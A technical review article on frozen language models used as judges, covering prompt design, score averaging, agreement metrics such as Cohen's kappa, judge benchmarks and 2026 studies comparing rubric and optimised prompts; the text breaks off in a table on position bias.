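# Using frozen language models to grade other models' outputs: fixed prompts, retrieved examples and regression on embeddings

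## What is a language-model judge, and how is it checked against people?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The output may be a summary, an answer to a question, a piece of code or a whole conversation, and the grade may be a number, a label such as "harmful", or a choice between two candidates. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. They adopted it because human grading is slow and expensive, and because much of what users ask a chatbot has no single right answer that a program could check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a comparison of 21 judges, refers to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

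Many people who use a judge keep it frozen, meaning that they don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They vary only the model's input or what they compute from its output. A frozen judge is quick to set up, but its grades may still be poor, so anyone who wants to rely on it first has to compare its grades with grades from people.

### One grading call

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate news summaries. In one call to the model, the item was a news article together with a summary of it. The rubric, meaning the written criteria and score levels that a judge has to apply, set a scale from 1 to 5 for coherence, defining a coherent summary as one that builds from one sentence to the next and is more than a collection of related facts. The prompt, which is all the text given to the model, contained a description of the task, the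 rubric, three steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, give a score), the article, the summary, and a blank form with the line "Coherence:". The model filled in the form with a number, and a program extracted the number from the reply and stored it as the score, a step called parsing.

In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the article is about a footballer who came on with seven minutes left, the summary has the wrong man coming on, and the score is 2.59. (The decimals come from averaging over the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probability.)

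In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted the judge to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that a program could find the rating. In one test of a similar prompt, Anthropic's early model Claude-v1 got the format wrong in 1% to 4% of comparisons, while GPT-4 never did.

Someone has to choose everything in a judge's prompt except the item being graded. For that reason, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines an evaluator as a model combined with a prompting strategy. By that definition, the same model with two different prompts is two judges, and each has to be checked separately.

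### Scores, pairs and reference answers

The coherence call is an example of pointwise grading, in which the judge scores or labels one output by itself. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one or marks a tie.

Zheng and colleagues describe the tradeoff between pairwise and pointwise grading. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, so comparing six models on one question takes 15 comparisons, and comparing twenty takes 190. Pointwise grading needs only one call per output, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Zheng and colleagues also converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into pairwise verdicts. Excluding ties, these verdicts matched human choices 85% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4's direct comparisons. With ties included, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 66% for direct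 comparisons.

Pairwise grading is not always more accurate than scoring responses one at a time. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested judges on three programming tasks and found that the best ones scored single responses almost as people did on two of them. The same kind of judge was inaccurate when it compared two responses, and often reversed its verdict when their order changed. Safety work often requires scoring single responses anyway, because knowing that one reply is less harmful than another does little to establish whether it is harmful.

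Either kind of grading can include a reference answer for the judge to consult. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt contained a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, in separate calls, so it had accepted wrong solutions even though it could solve such problems. The sample is small, but the effect is large. Reference answers are only available where a right answer exists, which excludes most essays, most advice and most questions about harm.

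### Why word overlap gave way

Before 2023, the usual automatic grades for text came from word-overlap metrics. BLEU and ROUGE, the best known, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They take little compute and give the same output the same score every time. But they need a reference for every item, and they give a low score to a good answer that is worded differently from the reference.

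Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The ROUGE variants, which measure word overlap, averaged between 0.17 and 0.21 against the human ratings, and GPT-4 with the G-Eval prompt reached 0.51. But UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, had already reached 0.47, so most of the gain over word overlap came before G-Eval. Prompting mainly added convenience, because a new task needs a new rubric but no training data.

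Some of ROUGE's earlier good reputation may have come from how researchers collected the human ratings. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) points out that ROUGE agrees well with human ratings on data where the raters scored each summary by how similar it was to a reference. The agreement was weak on SummEval, where raters worked without references.

How much a judge improves on overlap metrics also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues scored 450 model responses by hand and compared the best judges with ChrF++, one of the strongest overlap metrics. For translating code between programming languages, the correlation with human scores was 0.81 for the best judge and 0.34 for ChrF++. For writing code from a description, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.65, so there is little reason to prefer a judge for that task.

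*G-Eval* appeared in March 2023, and the paper that introduced MT-Bench followed in June. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. The questions are now old and easy, but researchers still use the human votes on the answers to test judges.

### Steering a judge without retraining it

There are three main ways to steer a frozen judge. The first is to write a fixed prompt in which only the item being graded changes. The second is to retrieve examples. For each new item, a program finds similar outputs that people have already graded and adds them to the prompt with their grades. The third is to fit a small regression that predicts the human grade from numbers that represent the text.

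Those numbers may be an embedding, a vector that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Zeng and colleagues used it to find, for a given instruction, a closely related one with a different meaning. A retrieval program finds graded examples in much the same way. The numbers may also be a model's internal activations, the values it computes while producing its reply. In that case, the small model that predicts a label from them is called a probe.

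Fine-tuning changes the judge's own weights by training on graded examples, whereas fitting a regression trains only the small model on top. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers trained specialised judges such as PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on crowdsourced preferences or on verdicts from stronger models like GPT-4. It also reports that fine-tuned judges tend to do well on benchmarks, but cites earlier work in which they often struggled with unfamiliar tasks. Changing the rubric requires a new training run for a fine-tuned judge, but only a prompt edit for a frozen one.

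Reward models are closely related to language-model judges. Developers usually fine-tune reward models on human preferences to output a single number for each response, then use that number to train other models.

### People as the yardstick

To check a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same outputs and count how often the judge's grades match theirs. People also disagree with one another, so the judge's agreement rate means little unless we know how often two people agree on the same items.

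The best-known comparison comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which removes more than a third of the votes. When ties are included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, respectively.

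A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that each voter picks the better answer nine times out of ten and errs at random. Two voters then agree 82% of the time (both right 81%, both wrong 1%), while a flawless judge agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate and still make mistakes. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is false if people and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's verdict. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The first votes may have been careless, or GPT-4's arguments may have been persuasive, and the data don't show which.

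Another check compares the judge with a single human expert. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) correlated one expert's scores with the average of three experts' scores, and did the same for ChatGPT's scores. The expert's correlation was much higher in most cases, but ChatGPT's was higher for fluency (0.89 against 0.84) in the comparison of whole summarisation systems. The test favours the expert, whose own scores make up a third of the average.

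People sometimes agree with each other too little for their judgments to be a useful check on a judge. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which people compared summaries by professional writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Accuracy, kappa, correlation and error

For labels, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which judge and human give the same label. It misleads when one label is rare, as harmful outputs usually are. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

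κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each grader assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If people call 10 of 100 outputs harmful, a judge that labels every output "safe" is right on 90, so p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is also 0.90, because the judge uses the "safe" label every time and people use it 90% of the time, so kappa is 0. A second judge flags 8 of the 10 harmful outputs and 6 of the 90 safe ones, so it is right on 8 + 84 = 92. It flags 14 outputs in all, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.788, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.62. The second judge is fairly good and the first is useless, but their accuracy differs by only two points. A third judge that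 flags only 2 harmful outputs and no safe ones also has 92% accuracy, but its kappa is about 0.31.

| Judge | Harmful outputs flagged (of 10) | Safe outputs flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Timid | 2 | 0 | 92% | 0.31 |
| Fairly good | 8 | 6 | 92% | 0.62 |

Kappa is a single number, so it does not show whether a judge's mistakes are missed harms or false alarms. Seeing that requires a separate error rate for each.

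Published kappas also need careful reading. Norman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matches human votes on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time but has a kappa of only 0.51, and they find a similar gap for all 21 judges. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement is too low to explain it. If the three labels (first better, second better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their agreement figure leaves out the items that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. Ties are hard for judges, so this difference probably explains much of the gap. Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound.

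Correlation is the usual measure for numerical scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human scores, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order. A constant error affects none of them. If people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score is too high. Such generous grading does occur. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes GPT-4 giving one system's summaries a 5 for consistency every time, which made the correlation impossible to compute because the formula divides by the spread of the scores and the spread was zero.

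Mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, detects this. In the example with four answers, it is 1. But it has the same weakness as accuracy. If people give 80 answers out of 100 a 4, ten a 3 and ten a 5, a judge that always says 4 has an error of only 0.2, even though its scores don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Mean absolute error is therefore best read together with correlation.

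The correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores also depends on whether it is computed over individual outputs or over each system's average. Averaging lets errors on individual outputs cancel out, so a judge can rank ten chatbots correctly while being wrong about many of their replies. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help someone find a single dangerous reply.

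### Three test sets for judges

Developers can collect new human labels to check a judge, but shared test sets let researchers compare judges on the same items. Three of these test sets are used often.

LLMBar, built by Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. The 100 natural pairs are adapted from existing data and are not designed to mislead. In the other 319 pairs, which are adversarial, the output that ignores the instruction often has the better tone or layout. Expert annotators agree on 94% of the set, so vague labels cannot explain a judge's poor score.

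JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and paired a correct response with a subtly wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, style offers few clues about which is correct. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. In 2024 GPT-4o did barely better than guessing, but newer models do much better. In the spring of 2026 Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, though they used a single verdict per pair, which is more lenient. GPT-4o scored 66.7% by that method.

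*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The test was made for reward models, but it also works for prompted judges. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties domain, shuffles the four responses and has the judge pick the best. In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, with 88.1% on safety and 61.9% on precise instruction following.

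Some of the labels in RewardBench 2 come from language models. In the safety domain, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o apply rubrics and then verified every example by hand. In the factuality domain, they labeled a response accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agreed on the label, and they only spot-checked the results. A judge's factuality score therefore partly measures its agreement with other judges.

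## How well can a judge grade from a fixed prompt?

The simplest way to steer a frozen judge is to use one prompt for every item. Some people refine this by splitting the rubric into parts, having a second model rewrite it, or running software that searches for better wording. In 2026, two teams compared such refinements with simpler alternatives, and the simpler ones mostly did better. Refinement may still be worthwhile, because neither team tuned a prompt on real human grades, and there is some evidence that doing so helps.

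### What goes into the prompt

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, divides a judge prompt into four parts. The instruction that explains the task and the scale that describes each score stay the same for every item, while the question (or request) and the response change.

Their prompt grades replies to harmful requests as 0 (refusal), 1 (minimal help), 2 (moderate help) or 3 (full compliance). It also includes rules for cases where careful graders could disagree. A reply with warnings still counts as harmful if it also carries out the behaviour, but not if it only discusses it. Code counts even if it has errors, but comments without code do not.

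The standard ratings prompt for RewardBench 2 is much less detailed. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and has the judge write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. It doesn't describe any of the ten levels, so the judge isn't told how a 6 differs from a 7.

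The explanation comes before the score because a language model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation can only influence a score that comes after it. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. Asking for an explanation may matter less for newer models that reason at length before they reply. Neither 2026 study tested this, since Dev and colleagues excluded reasoning models as too slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and Lail and Markham switched the reasoning off.

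### Four ways to elaborate on a rubric

Dev and colleagues use the term "single rubric" for the plain version, which is one call with the whole rubric in the prompt. They compared it with four more elaborate methods.

The list-of-items method suits tasks where experts can write down what a good answer must contain. The judge checks one item per call and gives 0 or 1, and a program adds up the marks. The longest list in the study, for a biology question, had 22 items, so grading one answer took 22 calls.

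Criteria decomposition is for more subjective rubrics. A model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale, and a program combines the judge's scores using weights. Dev and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the lowest error on a set of synthetic examples. In the essay rubric they print, the search gave 49% of the grade to structure and coherence and 8% to language and mechanics, although the experts' rubric contains no such weights.

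In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric according to a template, with the aim of clarifying the standard. The rewritten essay rubric opens with an invented expert, "Dr. Elena Vargas", then lists five dimensions, each with six levels, and rules for combining them. Under one rule, an essay at the lowest level on any dimension scores 1 overall. This changes the standard, because the original rubric asked for a holistic judgment, under which a well-argued essay with terrible grammar could score higher.

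In automatic prompt optimisation, a search program chooses the prompt's wording. Dev and colleagues used DSPy, a software library to which the user supplies graded examples and a measure of success. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), MIPROv2, the DSPy optimiser in RAND's study, varies the instruction and a small set of worked examples in the prompt together. It builds a statistical model of which combinations score well so that it has to try fewer of them. The user then uses the best prompt unchanged for every item.

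Searching for weights and searching for wording both require graded examples. Human-graded ones were scarce, so Dev and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write responses aimed at a particular score and had another model, o4-mini, grade them. They kept a response only if its grade matched the target score and its text was not too similar to one they already had. An expert then reviewed the labels and corrected any that seemed wrong.

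### RAND's comparison

The study used four datasets with expert grades:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, on a scale from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 harmful requests with replies from a range of models.
- BioTAQ: 48 long answers to specialised biology questions.
- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software interface, on a scale from 0 to 6.

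The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all old models by late 2026. Dev and colleagues measured mean absolute error and divided it by the width of the scale. On HarmBench, where scores run from 0 to 3, an error of 0.10 means the judge was off by 0.3 points on average.

These are the HarmBench errors, where lower is better:

| Judge model | Single rubric | Decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
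|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

The single rubric had the lowest error with every model. Decomposition raised the error by at least 70%, and metaprompting at least tripled it for most judges. The optimised prompts came close to the single rubric with four models but failed badly with GPT-4.1.

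RAND reports as its headline result that the single rubric cut normalised error by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline autograders (RAND's word for judges that score one response at a time). The baseline was Prometheus 1, an older fine-tuned judge, on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, and both also used the single rubric. The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the benefit of a stronger judge model, and the case for the single rubric over its rivals depends on comparisons within each row of the table.

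Those comparisons are more mixed on the other datasets. For the essays, metaprompting stayed within 0.006 of the single rubric for four of the five models. On the biology answers, the list of items did better than the single rubric with the three smaller models and worse with the two full-size ones. Its biggest advantage was with Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.155 against 0.263 for the single rubric). Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble with many criteria at once. That sounds plausible, but with only 48 answers, most of these gaps could be due to chance.

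Dev and colleagues also paid a few people without expert training to grade with the same rubrics. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was about 3 points lower than theirs. Grading 47 essays took each person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. On the biology answers, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. Each dataset had only three human graders, so this is a pilot, but the difference in cost is so large that its exact size hardly matters.

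For HarmBench, three people each voted 0 or 1 on whether a reply was harmful, and Dev and colleagues added up the votes to get a score from 0 to 3. The judge's rubric defines 1 as minimal help and 2 as moderate help. One vote out of three doesn't mean that a reply gives minimal help, so some of the remaining error may come from this mismatch.

### Why the elaborate methods failed

Dev and colleagues think that optimisation overfitted to the synthetic examples, finding prompts that suited them but not the real responses. Their results give this some support. With the kind of decomposed essay rubric that they went on to use, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on synthetic essays and 0.142 on real ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's error rose from 0.110 to 0.180. But the synthetic figures come from cross-validation, which tests on examples left out of the fitting, so overfitting to a small sample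 probably isn't the main problem. The synthetic essays seem to have been easier to grade, perhaps because Dev and colleagues kept only those on which two models agreed, which removed many of the borderline ones.

The published version of the optimised essay prompt also uses a scale from 1 to 4, although the experts graded from 1 to 6, so a judge that follows it can never give a 5 or a 6. Comparing the prompt with the original rubric could have revealed this error. The four sample essays in the prompt all have a score of 3 or 4, and the instruction forbids any commentary, so the judge can't give an explanation before the score. With optimised prompts, three of the five models had errors of 0.30 or more on the essays, compared with about 0.13 for the single rubric.

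Some of the other failures look like breakdowns too. On TwistDNA, four different models with optimised prompts all had an error of exactly 0.188, and their differences from the baseline match to the fourth decimal place. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Models that read the responses and disagreed about some wouldn't produce such similar numbers. More likely, the judges gave nearly every item the same score, or the program failed to read their replies. If so, these results show that particular prompts broke, and they are weak evidence about rewritten rubrics in general.

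Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and advise against metaprompting and DSPy unless evidence from the task favours them. This advice is sensible even if the two methods failed for avoidable reasons, because users have more to check in a long machine-written prompt.

### Getting a finer score from the same judge

A program can also do more with the judge's output without changing the prompt. Most judges give whole numbers, which are coarse. These scores are also noisy, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

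One remedy is to call the judge several times and average the scores. If a single score has variance σ², the average of *k* independent scores has variance σ²/*k*, so eight samples reduce the standard deviation to about a third. Averaging removes random noise but leaves any consistent error in place: if a judge is always one point too generous, so is its average. (Votes across several different judges are another form of averaging, with problems of their own.)

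The other remedy needs only one call. Before a model writes a token, the unit of text it produces, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Instead of taking the digit that the model happens to write, a program can read off the probability of each possible score *s* and compute the average. Liu and colleagues made this idea popular with G-Eval in 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a five-point scale, which amounts to

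score = Σ *s* · *p*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*s*), with both sums running over *s* = 1 to 5.

Dividing by the second sum matters because some of the probability may go to tokens that aren't scores. Suppose that a judge grades two summaries from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities:

| | "2" | "3" | "4" | Not a score | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.37 |
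| Summary B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.63 |

For summary A, the first sum is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.40 = 3.2, and the second is 0.95, so the weighted score is 3.2 / 0.95, or 3.37. Both summaries would normally get a 3, but the weighted scores show that the judge leans towards a 4 for A and a 2 for B. The average of many repeated samples would approach the same two numbers if the program left out replies without a score.

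Real probabilities are often much more lopsided. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives the natural logarithms of the probabilities for one piece of research that ChatGPT graded: −0.0032 for "3", −5.75 for "2" and −9.88 for "4". These convert to 99.7%, 0.3% and 0.005%, so the weighted score is 2.997. When one grade has nearly all the probability, weighting barely changes the score.

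If the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, the program has to distinguish the score from other digits, such as the one in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that grade answers about images, describes a search for the first digit after "Score:". This worked for at least 95% of outputs from two of the models, with cruder searches as a fallback. Some services report probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the top 20, and a score missing from that list got a nominal probability of 0.00001. If a service reports no probabilities, the only option is to sample repeatedly.

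### One more sentence and eight samples

Lail and Markham measured how much averaging and a small change to the prompt affect a judge's accuracy on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2. For each item, the judge scored four responses separately from 1 to 10. It got the item right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three, so ties for the top score counted as errors.

The change to the prompt was one sentence that depended on the question's category. For safety questions, it told the judge to focus on whether the response appropriately refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous content. For maths, it was about whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer correct. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences before they collected any data, so they could not choose the wording that happened to work best.

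OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged 71.7% of items correctly in a single call with the standard prompt. The extra sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, averaging eight samples raised it by 9.8, and using both brought it to 83.6%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best result in the panel, 85.8% with both techniques, but it reached 84.8% with averaging alone.

The first few samples matter most. GPT-5.4 rose to 77.3% with two samples and 78.4% with three. Weaker models gained more from averaging. With eight samples, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 64.8% to 79.2%, and the even smaller nano version rose from 52.3% to 71.4%. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 cost about five times as much as one, because the provider charges for the input only once. Eight from the mini version cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model. Averaging added 4.6 points even at temperature 0, where many people expect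 identical replies.

The extra sentence was less dependable. With a single call to GPT-5.4, most of its benefit came from safety and from maths, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. With eight samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the same maths sentence lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. There are only 183 maths items, but a drop of nearly 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who adds a sentence like this should test it on the model they plan to use.

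### How much of the gain is ties?

A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives two good responses the same score, while averages such as 8.875 and 9 rarely coincide. Lail and Markham report how often ties occurred. If these are ties for first place, subtraction gives the share of items on which GPT-5.4 preferred a wrong response outright:

| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong outright | Right among untied items |
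|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 90% |
| One call, extra sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 90% |
| Eight samples | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 85% |
| Eight samples, extra sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 86% |

Averaging removed ties on 15.9% of items. Right answers rose by 9.8 points and outright mistakes by 6.1, so the whole net gain came from broken ties. Adding the extra sentence to a single call also helped only by breaking ties, and it left the rate of outright mistakes unchanged. Some of the broken ties reflect real discrimination, because right answers rose more than mistakes, but the scoring rule makes the improvement look larger than it is.

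We can estimate how much the gain would shrink if ties were broken at random. If every tie were between two responses, one of them correct, the single call would score 81.9% and eight samples 83.8%, so the gain would fall from 9.8 points to about 2. If every tie involved all four responses, the gain would be about 6. The actual gain depends on what kinds of ties there were, which Lail and Markham don't report.

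Most of the benefit of averaging scores may not carry over to judgments of single outputs, such as deciding whether one reply is harmful, because these involve no ties. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.3 of a point on the ten-point scale, so averaging would change few verdicts, mainly those near a cutoff. It should help more with small, noisy judges.

### Where the two studies agree

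One study measured error against expert scores and the other measured choice of the best response, but their findings agree fairly well. In both, a plain prompt describing what matters did about as well as anything more complicated. Lail and Markham tried putting an already scored example in the prompt, which added nothing once they averaged eight samples. They also tried blending the scores of a small and a large model. The blend reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out items, below the 81.5% from simply averaging the large model's scores. As with RAND's optimised prompts, tuning helped only on the data used for it.

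The effect of the extra sentence shows that wording matters, but this doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's conclusion. The standard RewardBench 2 prompt gives little detail, while RAND's single rubrics already described each score thoroughly. These results don't prove it, but the most likely explanation is that clearer criteria help until the prompt covers what graders need to know, and that more detail adds little after that.

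### Tuning a prompt on human grades

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of optimised judge prompts. Its optimiser had real responses with human grades, which RAND's never had. The data were conversations between customers and online-shop chatbots, in German and English, that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge graded 500 conversation turns in sequence, and at six points the optimiser could revise the prompt using the human scores for the turns so far.

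The simplest of the several optimisers tried rewrites only the rubric. A stronger model drafts twelve candidates, six from scratch and six by revising the current rubric, and the program keeps whichever of these or the current rubric does best on a small set of graded turns. Another optimiser, GEPA, has a model examine the prompt's failures and propose changes, and it keeps several candidates that do well on different kinds of items.

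Kleinkop and colleagues give detailed results for one type of sequence, on which the optimised prompts had a lower error than the original prompt for all twelve combinations of judge and optimiser. The median reduction was 8% to 33% with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and 30% to 44% with Google's open-weight Gemma 4. These reductions are large, but the original prompt was easy to beat because a program had generated it from a description of the criteria. They did not compare the optimised prompts with a full rubric written by experts.

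Part of the gain may also have come from learning which scores were common. Partway through each sequence, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of human scores. Three of the rubric-rewriting setups had more than halved the error before the change. All three did worse than the original prompt just after it, then recovered with further revisions. Kleinkop and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with the setups having specialised to the earlier mix of scores, though their experiments don't prove it.

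A much smaller test had a similar result. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that a DSPy optimiser, which adds human-graded examples to the prompt, raised agreement with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86. The optimiser used 20 graded samples, and the test set had only ten.

Other reports of success measure agreement between judges, which can all be wrong in the same way. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), prompts optimised with GEPA raised Cohen's kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0 to 0.745. Han and Kim (2026) tested this directly in *Agreement Without Alignment* by having a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, without using any human grades. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (the difference in Kendall's correlation was −0.007, with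 a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

Even with human grades to work from, an optimiser may delete an instruction that its examples don't test. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an optimiser that lets the user freeze chosen sections, such as safety clauses or the output format, while it edits the rest. Freezing the scale would have kept RAND's essay prompt at 1 to 6, but the grades could still have been poor. Acharya and colleagues point out that changes elsewhere in a prompt can alter how a model responds to the frozen text. An optimised prompt therefore still needs to be compared with the plain rubric on human-graded items that the optimiser has never used.

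## Which errors remain when the prompt is good?

A judge with a well-written prompt still makes random errors, which averaging several calls reduces, and systematic errors, which averaging leaves in place. If its scores are off by *b* on average and have variance σ² around that average, the expected squared error of the mean of *k* independent calls is

*b*² + σ²/*k*.

Averaging repeated scores hardly helps if the judge is one point too generous and its scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6. A single score is then typically off by 1.17 points, and the mean of eight scores by 1.02.

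### Repeating the same call

Test-retest inconsistency means that a judge gives different verdicts on the same item when the same call is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. A task's flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict, so a 43 to 7 split gives a flip rate of 14%.

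The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Most of the instability came from about half the tasks, mainly in coding, writing and reasoning. One task reached 56%, which is possible because ties count as a third verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate (the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). Answer order also varied randomly between trials, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance. On average, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But the 50-trial verdict comes from the same judge, and the study had no human labels, so we don't know how often the majority was right.

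### Swapping the two answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often the preferred answer changes. They may also check whether the changes favour one position overall.

Norman and colleagues ran both this test and the repeat test in their comparison of 21 judges, which produced about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench, all at temperature 0. They measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha. These are some of their results on MT-Bench:

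| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts changed by swapping | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |

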